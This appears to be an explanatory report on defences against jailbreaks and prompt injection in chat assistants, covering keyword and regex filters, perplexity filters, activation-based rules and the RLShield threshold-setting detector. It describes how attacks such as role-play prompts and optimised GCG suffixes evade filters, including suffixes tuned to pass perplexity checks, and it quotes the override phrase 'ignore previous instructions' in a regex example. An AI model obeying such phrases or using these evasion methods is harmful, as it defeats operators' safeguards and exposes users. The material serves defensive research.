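# Adaptive and Fixed Defences Against Adversarial Inputs to Conversational AI

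## What counts as an adversarial input, and what makes a defence fixed or adaptive?

A conversational AI system is a program that holds a dialogue with a person in ordinary language. Most current systems run on a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. The organisation that offers the system, its operator, sets rules on what it may produce. An adversarial input is a message, or a series of messages, written to make the system break those rules. Operators respond with defences such as lists of banned words, cut-off scores, separate models that label messages as safe or unsafe, and further training of the language model. Some of these defences stay the same from the day of release, while others adjust, and researchers use the word "adaptive" for several different kinds of adjustment.

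### Where a defence can act

Suppose a film-streaming service runs an assistant that recommends films, and forbids it to give away endings. A user asks how a thriller ends, and the assistant declines. The user then asks it to play the screenwriter and read the last page of the script aloud to the crew. The new message contains no banned word, and a film student could send it in good faith.

If the user wants the ending and the assistant complies, the user has carried out a jailbreak, an adversarial input by the user that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Role-play is a familiar form. *Explained*, Kumari's article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, also lists coded language, unusual spellings, translation and a gradual approach over several exchanges. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) of defences that sit outside the model, adds automated attacks.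 Some use an optimisation procedure to refine a string of characters until the model complies, and others use a second language model to write the prompt and revise it after each failure.

The service can check the message, the whole conversation or the reply. A check on the message runs before the model receives anything, so a blocked message uses no further computation. Wang and colleagues note that such checks may miss harmful content inside a request that looks benign, and the screenwriter message is such a request. A check on the whole conversation can also use the previous turn, in which the user asked for the ending. A check on the reply can test whether the draft gives away the plot, however the request was worded, but it adds a delay while the model produces the draft.

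The remaining place for a defence is the model itself. The service can train it further to decline disguised requests, or measure its internal signals while it generates a reply. Kumari reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is developing classifiers that use these signals and can interrupt a reply partway through. Such classifiers require access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model through an online interface do not have. Large operators combine defences in several places. In a July 2026 post on its model Claude Fable 5, the AI developer Anthropic lists classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

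The service also has to decide what to do after an alarm. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried two responses, a stock apology and a switch to a topic drawn at random from 1,087 safe ones. Either is adequate when the alarm is right, but after a false alarm a user with an ordinary question gets no answer. Xu and colleagues point out that a chatbot that evades every turn is inoffensive but far from engaging.

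### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is a related problem. Here it means an instruction, hidden in material the model reads, that competes with the user's own instructions. For example, a user might ask the film assistant to summarise a review on a web page, where the page's author has hidden a line telling the assistant to recommend only one studio's films. The user gets worse advice despite having done nothing wrong.

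Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies a good deal. The software developer Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection exploits an application that joins untrusted input to a prompt its developer wrote, whereas jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters inside the model. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software security foundation OWASP, instead classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A published figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include attempts that other researchers would count as jailbreaks. The programming site Real Python separates direct injection, where the user supplies the instruction, from indirect injection, where a third party plants it in a web page, a document or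 the output of a tool. Prompt injection here means indirect injection.

The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters because a defence can use different information against each. A defence against jailbreaks has to infer what the user wants, while a defence against hidden instructions can also use the origin of the text, since a web page should have no authority over the assistant. From here on, this report covers jailbreaks and uses evidence on prompt injection only where it also applies to them.

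### Counting attacks caught and harmless messages blocked

Suppose the film service tests a detector on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. The detector scores each message and flags it as harmful if the score is above a set value, called the threshold. The results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

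Recall is the share of attacks caught, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ (0.64 + 0.80), or about 71%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a detector that flagged everything would still have a low F1, about 18%, because its recall would be 100% but its precision only 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%.

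Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Anthropic describes this choice as the size of a "safety margin". For Fable 5, the company chose a larger margin than for earlier models and accepted a higher rate of false positives. A cybersecurity request therefore has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of attacks in the test, which makes them easy to misread. If the same detector handles 100,000 messages, of which only 100 are attacks, it still catches 80 but now flags 4,995 harmless messages. Precision drops to about 1.6%, although recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged.

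The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output. It can be lower than the share that gets past the detector, because the model may still refuse. If 20 of 100 attacks get past the detector and the model refuses 15 of them, the attack success rate is 5%. Wang and colleagues call the share that gets past the "pass guardrail rate". They count a jailbreak as successful only when the defence allows the exchange and a judge finds that the reply meets the attacker's harmful goal, so the measured success rate depends on the judge as well as the defence.

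### Breaking a classifier and retraining it

Work on these defences goes back to efforts to keep offensive language out of chatbots. The developers of the chatbot Tay shut it down after users provoked it into offensive output. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed a routine from software security in which some people write a program and others look for its faults. They trained a classifier to recognise offensive comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on these messages and had the workers try again.

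Workers could earn up to five points a round, with two tries for each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the retrained one. This added requirement explains very little of the fall, because fewer than 1% of messages in those rounds got past the retrained classifier but were caught by the original.

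The attacks changed as workers tried to beat the classifier. When Dinan and colleagues asked workers for offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity. In the third adversarial round 1.2% did, while the share containing "not" rose from 2.8% to 9.8%. The classifier trained on the workers' attacks reached an F1 of 67.6% on attacks from all three rounds. A comparison classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages reached 41.8%, so the kind of data mattered and not only the amount. The test attacks came from the same rounds as the training attacks, so the 67.6% does not measure how the classifier would do on an unseen attack, meaning one of a kind absent from its training data. On the original Wikipedia comments, recall rose from about 82% to 86%, but precision fell from about 85% to 71%.

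A fourth round gives some idea of what happens with a new kind of attack. Workers now saw part of a conversation and had to add an offensive reply, and their average score went back up to 2.89. They could insult someone by implication, for example by answering a person who loves to read with "reading the menu doesnt count". After Dinan and colleagues retrained once more, a classifier that received the earlier turns as a separate part of its input reached an F1 of 66.4%, against 59.0% for the same design without them. But adding the earlier turns lowered the F1 of a much simpler classifier, which averages the words of a text, from 37.1% to 23.6%.

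Xu and colleagues then applied the routine to the chatbot. Workers held 14-turn conversations with it and tried to provoke unsafe replies, which produced 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. The researchers used the dialogues to train a classifier that takes context into account. They also tried to make the chatbot itself safer by putting safe replies into its training data wherever a classifier flagged unsafe content. The chatbot then needs no separate classifier after release. This is useful for openly published models, because anyone who downloads one can remove a separate safety layer.

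### Four meanings of "adaptive"

The classifier of Dinan and colleagues changed from round to round and then stopped changing. Whether it counts as adaptive depends on which of these properties the word refers to:

- **Learning from data.** Developers fit the decision rule to examples and do not write it by hand.
- **Adjusting to the input or conversation.** The same message can get a different verdict in a different conversation. For instance, a detector might flag a message at a score of 0.8 in a fresh conversation and at 0.5 once the user has met a refusal.
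- **Training against a changing attacker.** The attacks in the training data respond to earlier versions of the defence, as they did when the crowdworkers came back for another round.
- **Updating after release.** The operator, or an automatic process, changes the defence in response to what happens in use.

A defence can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, a guard model (a separate model that labels messages or replies as safe or unsafe) is learned from data, but it is fixed if nobody updates it after release. Suppose a company trains one on 100,000 labelled messages and releases it in January. If the company doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), a message that gets through in February will still get through in June, however many people report it.

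A fixed defence applies the same decision rule to every input and does not change after release. An adaptive defence adjusts to the input or conversation, trains against a changing attacker, or updates after release, and any description of a defence as adaptive needs to specify which of these it does. Learning from data is so common that it does not by itself make a defence adaptive in this report.

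Wang and colleagues use "adaptive" in yet another way. They contrast "static" defences with "dynamic (adaptive)" ones and define a dynamic defence as one that alters the input. SmoothLLM fits their definition because it makes several copies of a message, changes each copy at random, and takes a vote over the model's replies to decide whether the original was safe. In this report it counts as fixed, because it puts every message through the same routine and that routine doesn't improve with experience. Wang and colleagues also class the perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns too low a probability, as model-based because a model computes the score. Here it falls under rule-based detection, which covers hand-written conditions such as banned words, text patterns or a cut-off on a simple statistic.

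| Defence | Learned from data? | Adaptive in what sense? | What stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Only the language model behind the score | None | One cut-off for all messages |
| SmoothLLM | No | None, although it alters the message | The routine of random changes and a vote |
| Llama Guard, Meta's guard model | Yes | Adjusts to the input: it labels a reply together with the prompt | The weights of a released version |
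| Conversation classifier of Dinan and colleagues | Yes | Adjusts to the conversation; trained against changing attackers | The weights after the last round |
| Cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Updates after release: Anthropic may change them in the light of real use | The safety margin, until Anthropic resets it |

### How a defender learns to choose an action

A detector only flags a message or lets it through, but the film assistant could also ask the user what the last page is for. Reinforcement learning lets a system learn such choices by trial and error. At each step, the learner observes a state (here, the conversation so far) and takes an action (here, answering, refusing or asking a question). It then receives a reward, a number the designer assigned to the outcome. The policy is the learned rule that maps observed states to actions.

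The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole conversation, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of sum to explain how someone who manipulates an AI agent's rewards can make an unintended action the best choice.

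Suppose 70% of the people who send the screenwriter message are students with a harmless question about script layout, and 30% are attackers who want the ending. The designer gives +1 for answering a student or refusing an attacker, −1 for refusing a student and −4 for giving away an ending. On average, answering at once scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, and refusing scores 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. Asking a question scores −0.2 for the user's trouble, but if the reply makes clear what the user wants, the next action scores +1. With γ at 0.9, asking is then worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7.

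The defender has to estimate these figures. Many methods use a critic, a learned function that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Early in training, the defender acts more or less at random. After each action, the critic's estimate moves towards the reward received plus the discounted value of what comes next. If the estimate for asking is 0.2 and a conversation yields 0.7, a learning rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap and raises the estimate to 0.25. At the same time, the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates. After many conversations, the defender usually asks a question at this point but answers a request for a good comedy straight away. Such a policy adjusts to the conversation even if the operator freezes it at release.

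The outcome depends heavily on the rewards. If the designer counts only what happens with attackers and gives 0 for anything done to a student, refusing is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and asking only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The defender then learns to refuse everyone who sends the message. The outcome also depends on whether users answer the question honestly. If half the attackers pose as students, the value of asking drops from 0.7 to about 0.03. If all of them do, it drops to −0.56, so refusing at once is better.

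## How do rule-based detectors work, and what do they miss?

A rule-based detector checks each message against a hand-written condition, which may concern the message's words, the order of its characters, or a statistic that measures how unusual the text is.

### Words and patterns

Suppose the film service puts "ending" and "kill" on a list of banned words. The detector then blocks "Tell me the ending" but lets through "Who is still alive in the last scene?" If it matches "ending" inside longer words, it also blocks "I'm sending this to my sister". Restricting the search to whole words fixes this, but the detector still blocks a user who asks how to kill the program because the video player has frozen, or one who wants to watch *Kill Bill*. An exception for "kill the program" lets the first user through, but it also lets through "How do I kill the program director?"

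Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, say that keyword rules are popular because they need little computation, but that attackers easily evade them by paraphrasing a request, obscuring its spelling or spreading it over several turns. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports that a static keyword filter caught 82% of attacks, but only 69% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. The paper used the filter as a comparison for its own detector, so the researchers had little reason to tune it.

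A regular expression is a more precise tool that describes a set of strings in a compact notation. For example, `ignore (all |any )?(previous|prior|earlier) instructions` matches nine phrases, from "ignore previous instructions" to "ignore any earlier instructions". Another pattern might allow dots or spaces between letters to catch "e.n.d.i.n.g". Neither would catch "disregard what they told you before".

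In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) tested 75 hand-written patterns for detecting ten categories of prompt injection, a term Corll uses to include role-play jailbreaks and attempts to override the system's instructions. The patterns had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 14.1%, so almost every alarm was correct, but the patterns missed most attacks. Corll reports these figures for a test set with 248 attacks, which cannot be correct, because 14.1% of that set is 35 attacks and a single false alarm would lower precision from 100% to 97.2%. The figures probably come from a larger set.

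Pattern-based rules also flag text that only quotes an attack. A rule that matches "ignore previous instructions" flags both a teacher who asks why the phrase works on chatbots and someone who tries it. More training data does not easily remove this problem. Corll's own learned classifier, which relies on short sequences of characters, flagged 51.9% of a collection of security documents that quote or discuss attacks.

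### Perplexity

Some rules ignore what the words are and measure how predictable they are. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. If every token has a probability of 0.1, each logarithm is about −2.303. The average negative logarithm is 2.303, and the perplexity is its exponential, 10. If every token has a probability of 0.001, each logarithm is about −6.908 and the perplexity is 1,000.

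The request to play the screenwriter and read out the last page is ordinary English, so its perplexity might be near 10 whether a student or an attacker sends it. A perplexity filter catches a different kind of jailbreak, in which an optimisation procedure adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. The procedure picks tokens for their effect on the model, not for readability, so the string is usually gibberish. The best-known procedure is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), published in 2023. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that an early study by Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, and that a cut-off near that value worked best.

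A perplexity filter that scores a whole message can miss a short string of gibberish in a long request. Suppose a harmful request has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and the attacker adds 20 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each to the end. The added string alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole message has a perplexity of 100 and passes a cut-off of 1,000. A windowed filter scores short stretches of text, such as ten tokens at a time, and flags the message if any stretch exceeds the cut-off. In this example, the last two stretches each score 10,000.

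Harmless text can also be improbable. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of three short sentences under GPT-2, an early language model. "This film is good" scores 137 and "This film is bad" scores 237, while "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. A cut-off of 1,000 would block a user for a typing error. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's model, warns of the same problem with code, web addresses and mathematics. In its tests, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text.

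*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a simpler statistic, the number of characters per token, to catch messages in code or cipher. Tokenizers give common strings their own token and split rare ones into small pieces. For example, "screenplay" might take two tokens, which is five characters per token. A cipher that shifts each letter 13 places turns it into "fperracynl", which might take five tokens, or two characters per token. The method doesn't need a language model to compute probabilities, but it misses jailbreaks written in plain English.

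### Perplexity filters against an optimised attack

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whole-text and windowed filters against GCG, which appeared the same year. The attack optimised a 20-token suffix over 500 steps on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. Without a defence, it succeeded in 79% of attempts on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco.

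The researchers set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. Every request in the collection therefore passed by design, and the filter only had to detect the suffix. Across five models, at most 1% of the attacks got past the whole-text filter and none got past the windowed one.

Jain and colleagues then adapted the attack to the filter by optimising for a suffix that was both effective and probable. With a weight of 0.1 on low perplexity, nearly all attacks passed the whole-text filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and at higher weights the attack stopped working. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the share that passed the ten-token window from 17% to 32%, and average attack success from 32% to 52%. The researchers concluded that meeting both aims was difficult with the optimisers of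 the time, but left open whether better ones would succeed.

The filters flagged a considerable share of harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of normal instructions, the whole-text filter flagged an average of 6.3% of prompts and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one in ten harmless queries, and suggested sending flagged messages to another defence. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, discusses these experiments but still describes perplexity filters as having a low false-positive rate.

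Jain and colleagues also tested paraphrasing as a defence, using ChatGPT to rewrite each message before the protected model reads it. The rewriting usually removes the adversarial suffix. On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. On Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix, it fell only from 96% to 88%. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of replies to harmless instructions, by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco.

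Perplexity filters have little to detect in jailbreak prompts written in fluent language. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. They ran a windowed detector on the prompts at five cut-offs for each of six models, and it flagged nothing in the resulting 3,000 records. Those records reuse the same 100 prompts, so they are not 3,000 independent tests, and the detector used a ratio between tokens rather than the plain cut-off of 1,000. The attack success rate was still lower with the filter (11.5%) than without it (13.3%), and on one model, Phi-4, it fell from 24% to 11%. A filter that flags nothing can't have prevented those attacks, so differences of this size can arise from something else, such as random variation in the replies.

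Automated attacks don't always produce gibberish. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined a later attack called BEAST on 21 examples. The attack raised the average perplexity in nine of them and the maximum perplexity in only two. Perplexity also varied so much between ordinary examples that any single cut-off would have produced many errors. The paper recommends using a perplexity filter only alongside other defences.

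### Why operators still use rules

Despite these gaps, rules suit the first check on a message, which Corll argues must be fast and predictable because it runs on every request. The 75 patterns took less than a millisecond per message, give the same verdict each time, and contain no instructions that a message could override. A language model used as a detector reads the attacker's text, which may be written to influence its verdict. Perplexity can also take little extra computation, since a model computes the necessary probabilities when it processes a prompt.

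When a user complains about a blocked message, staff can see which characters matched which pattern and decide whether the pattern is too broad. A perplexity score is less informative because it shows that the text was improbable but not whether it was harmful.

Rules also allow exact control. Suppose a studio asks the film service to keep the title of a new film secret until 1 March. An engineer can block that title and delete the rule on the day, without affecting the assistant's other replies. Engineers can fix a known weakness just as quickly. If users on a forum share a jailbreak that always begins with the same sentence, an engineer can add a pattern for that sentence the same afternoon and test it on last week's messages to count the harmless ones it would have blocked. A learned detector would need new examples and more training. The fix works only until someone rewords the sentence,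 and a person has to notice the attack first, except in systems that write their own rules.

### Rules over a model's activations

The rules described so far all depend on the surface of the text. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) instead apply hand-written rules to the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes each token. They define 23 "cognitive elements", such as creating content, making a threat or telling the user to click on something. For each element, they collect short example texts and ask the model to revise them while thinking about that element. They record the activations during the revision and train a small network on them to recognise which elements are present at each token.

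A rule then combines elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or opening a malicious link, is:

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

A birthday poem contains only the first element, so it does not trigger the rule. An email that tells the reader to click a link and confirm a password does. Read literally, the rule is also triggered by a newsletter in which the film service invites subscribers to click through to this week's releases. In most of the experiments, the rule covered the whole conversation, so the elements could occur in different replies.

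To test the method, Rozenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate conversations for nine kinds of misuse, along with 500 harmless conversations on related topics for each. With Mistral-7B as the protected model, the false-positive rate was at most 2% in every category. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations let through, was 96%. A classifier trained to recognise each kind of misuse directly from the activations reached 92%, with an average false-positive rate of 7%. This suggests that dividing misuse into smaller elements helps, at least on conversations written by a language model.

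GAVEL's results were less even on conversations from outside the study. It flagged 0.8% of those from the DialogueSum dataset but 8.8% of those from UltraChat, about the rate that Jain and colleagues had found untenable. It still worked after changes of wording that defeat a list of English phrases. Its example texts were all in English, but in tests on four kinds of misuse, its recall was 95% to 97% in Spanish and 86% to 98% in Mandarin. GAVEL added less than 1% to computing time.

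An operator can edit a GAVEL rule without retraining anything if the network already recognises the elements in it. A new element requires new examples and further training. The operator also needs access to the model's activations, and each model requires its own recognising network, but organisations can share the rules and example texts as plain text. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* compares this plan to the rule sets that security teams share for Snort, which detects network intrusions, and YARA, which identifies malicious files. It describes GAVEL, which its developers took to the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, as still a research project. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect that an attacker would struggle to carry out a scam without producing the relevant elements, but they leave attacks designed to avoid those elements to future work.

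## How is a detector trained by reinforcement learning?

A keyword list or a perplexity filter applies the same condition to every message. Developers can build a more flexible detector by using reinforcement learning to train either an agent that chooses a threshold for each message or a guard model that reasons about a message before giving a verdict. In both cases, they reward correct verdicts. An early example, *A Reinforcement Learning-based Offensive semantics Censorship System for Chatbots* (Cai, Han and colleagues, 2022), retrained a chatbot to give fewer offensive replies, using the score of an ordinary supervised classifier as the reward.

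### How RLShield scores a prompt

*RLShield* (Tong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak detector that compares a new prompt with known ones, computes a harmfulness score, and then chooses the threshold for that score.

The comparison uses a reference base of 25,736 safe and 24,381 unsafe prompts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new prompt, the detector finds the three most similar safe prompts and the three most similar unsafe ones, then draws two from each group at random. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to build a weapon in Minecraft. The safe matches are about tools and building in video games, while the unsafe ones are about missiles and armed drones.

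Tong and colleagues first had a language model write variants of the reference prompts to simulate how attacks vary. However, for unsafe prompts, the model was instructed to make the harm more explicit, whereas a jailbreak usually disguises it. In a manual check of 100 variants, about 95% kept their original safety label.

The score comes from the gradients of a language model, which show how to change each parameter slightly to make the reply "Sure" more likely. The method relies on the observation that these gradients are similar across jailbreak prompts but different for safe prompts.

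Comparing every parameter would be slow and add noise, so the researchers first look for layers in which the model's representations of safe and unsafe prompts are further apart than in the layer before. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, they found 12 such layers. Within these, they keep only the rows and columns of parameters whose gradients best separate unsafe references from safe ones. This leaves about 124 million parameters, compared with 821 million for GradSafe, an earlier detector that also uses gradients. Computing time falls from 0.107 to 0.036 seconds per prompt.

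The harmfulness score is the average similarity between the new prompt's gradients and those of its unsafe references:

harmfulness(x) = (1/|P|) × Σ cos(gᵢ(x), ḡᵢ)

Here P is the set of selected rows and columns, gᵢ(x) is the new prompt's gradient on row or column i, and ḡᵢ is the average gradient of the unsafe references on the same row or column. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If P contained only three rows, with cosines of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be 0.30.

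### How RLShield chooses a threshold

RLShield then uses an agent, a small neural network with 5.31 million parameters, to choose the threshold for the score, whereas a conventional detector would use a fixed threshold.

The agent observes a state with three parts. The first contains compressed embeddings of the prompt and its safe and unsafe references. The second contains the prompt's length, its perplexity, whether it is in English, and the mean and variance of its tokens' log-probabilities. The third contains measures of how positive or negative the wording is and how much of it appears in a lexicon of hurtful words. The harmfulness score is not part of the state.

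The agent's action is a threshold between −0.1 and 0.5, and the detector flags the prompt if its score is higher. The training data label each prompt as safe or unsafe but do not give a correct threshold for it. Tong and colleagues therefore reward the agent according to the verdict that its threshold produces. If d is the distance between the score and the threshold, the reward is:

- min(10 × d, 1.5) for a correct verdict
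- −1 − 5 × d for a wrong verdict

Suppose an unsafe prompt scores 0.30. At a threshold of 0.20, the detector flags it, and the agent's reward is 10 × 0.10 = 1.0. At a threshold of 0.40, the detector misses it, and the reward is −1 − 5 × 0.10 = −1.5. The reward reaches its cap of 1.5 at a threshold of 0.15, so lowering the threshold further does not increase it.

The reward penalises a missed attack and a false alarm equally. A safe prompt that scores 0.30 earns −1.5 at a threshold of 0.20, the same as the unsafe prompt earns at a threshold of 0.40. Designers can also penalise the two errors differently. *TraceGuard* (2026), a method that checks a model's reasoning for hidden backdoors, sets a larger penalty for a missed backdoor than for a false alarm.

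Rewarding distance from the threshold is meant to keep scores well clear of it, but it can also teach the agent to flag safe prompts. For example, a group of prompts with near-identical features might contain 80% unsafe prompts that score 0.30 and 20% safe prompts that score 0.20. A threshold of 0.25 classifies them all correctly but gives a reward of only 0.5 per prompt, because every score is close to it. A threshold of 0.15 gives 1.5 on the unsafe prompts and −1.25 on the safe ones, an average of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−1.25) = 0.95. The agent would therefore learn to flag the whole group, including the safe prompts that a threshold of 0.25 would have classified correctly.

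Tong and colleagues train the agent with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for choosing from a continuous range of actions. The agent, or actor, assigns probabilities to thresholds, and the algorithm draws one and records the reward. Two critics learn to predict that reward from the state and the threshold. The actor then shifts towards thresholds with a high predicted reward, by minimising:

λ × log π(a | s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a))

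Here π(a | s) is the probability of threshold a in state s, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the critics' predictions. Using the lower prediction makes an overestimate by one critic less likely to influence the actor. The first term penalises concentrating on a few thresholds, so the actor keeps trying others, and λ sets the size of this penalty. Training takes about 0.2 hours on one graphics processor.

Every prompt is a separate episode with one action and one immediate reward, so the critics predict the reward for a single verdict. Training does not take later turns of the conversation into account. RLShield is adaptive in that it adjusts to the input, but neither the agent nor the reference base changes after release unless the operator updates them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the reference base may become outdated as new jailbreaks appear.

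### How much the threshold helps

Tong and colleagues tested the detector on three datasets. ToxicChat contains messages that people sent to a public chatbot. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones, and 200 unsafe prompts. WildGuardTest mixes plain requests with adversarial ones. The table shows the results, in per cent, with Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers replaced the agent with a fixed threshold and left the rest of the detector unchanged.

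| Test set | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Fixed | 68.2 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| ToxicChat | Set by the agent | 89.2 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| XSTest | Fixed | 87.0 | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| XSTest | Set by the agent | 95.3 | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| WildGuardTest | Fixed | 82.5 | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| WildGuardTest | Set by the agent | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.8 |

The agent raises F1 on all three datasets, but on ToxicChat and XSTest it lowers recall, so the whole gain there comes from precision. On XSTest, the agent reduces false alarms from about 29 to 9 of the 250 safe prompts, but the detector misses 18 of the 200 unsafe prompts, up from 7. The agent would suit an operator who mainly wants to avoid blocking ordinary users, but one more worried about a successful attack might prefer the fixed threshold.

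Raising a fixed threshold also gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Tong and colleagues do not state the value of their fixed threshold or how they chose it. Some of the gain on ToxicChat and XSTest could therefore come from a better threshold overall rather than from adjusting it for each prompt. Comparing the agent with a fixed threshold tuned on the same validation data would show how much. WildGuardTest is better evidence for the agent, because precision and recall both rise there.

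The other parts of RLShield contribute more than the agent. Without the retrieved references, F1 falls to 59.5% on ToxicChat, 82.4% on XSTest and 74.4% on WildGuardTest. Removing the selection of layers and parameters also lowers F1 more than removing the agent does on XSTest and WildGuardTest, and about as much on ToxicChat.

The gap between RLShield and general models is smaller than the gap in the ablation. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, reached F1 scores of 72.8%, 90.7% and 86.6% on the three datasets without training for the task. RLShield is 6 points ahead on ToxicChat but only 0.2 points ahead on WildGuardTest, although its agent had trained on examples from the same sources as these tests.

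Most of the harmful prompts in these datasets are not jailbreaks. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.1% of the messages in ToxicChat are toxic but only 1.75% are jailbreak attempts, and that 337 of the 749 harmful prompts in WildGuardTest are adversarial. RLShield's results therefore measure how well it recognises harmful requests in general and would not reveal a weakness against disguised ones.

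### Does the agent need reinforcement learning?

The agent can act as a second classifier that overrules the detector, because its features contain a good deal of information about whether a prompt is harmful. If they indicate a harmful prompt, the agent can set the threshold at −0.1, and the detector will flag the prompt at almost any score. If they indicate a harmless one, it can choose 0.5, which lets nearly anything through. The published thresholds fit this explanation on ToxicChat, where harmful prompts more often receive low thresholds. On WildGuardTest the thresholds for harmful and harmless prompts overlap more, and on XSTest they all lie in a fairly narrow range, between about 0.15 and 0.33.

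A second classifier may be useful, but developers usually train classifiers by supervised learning, which adjusts a model to match labelled examples. Tong and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does better because the reward also encourages a margin between score and threshold. They compared the agent with a linear model and a fine-tuned version of BERT, an older language model often used for classification. Both are supervised models that predict a threshold from the same information as the agent. All figures are F1 in per cent, again with Llama-3.1-8B.

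| Method | ToxicChat | XSTest | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 69.0 | 30.5 | 76.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 68.2 | 49.8 | 79.1 |
| Fixed threshold | 70.7 | 91.5 | 83.9 |
| RLShield's agent | 78.8 | 93.1 | 86.8 |

Both supervised models do worse than the fixed threshold on every dataset. On XSTest they also do worse than a detector that flags everything, which would have an F1 of about 62%. The linear model could have matched a fixed threshold by giving every feature a weight of zero. Results this poor suggest a problem with the baselines, so they are weak evidence of what supervised learning can do.

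One possible cause is the baselines' formula, which estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe as σ(score − threshold). The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The scores cover a narrow range, and with a threshold of 0, raising the score from 0 to 0.4 increases the probability only from 50% to 60%. To predict a probability of 95%, the model needs a threshold about 3 below the score. Training therefore pushes the thresholds far outside the range of the scores, and the scores hardly affect the verdict. If Tong and colleagues used the formula as published, the baselines were close to text classifiers that ignored the gradients. The agent avoided this problem because its thresholds had to stay between −0.1 and 0.5.

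There is also a more basic reason to doubt that the task requires reinforcement learning. Trial and error is useful when the reward for an untried action is unknown. Here, the developers know each training prompt's score and label, so they can calculate the reward at every threshold in advance. They could train the same network directly on that reward, with the same limits on the threshold. Tong and colleagues do not report this comparison, which would separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of the reward.

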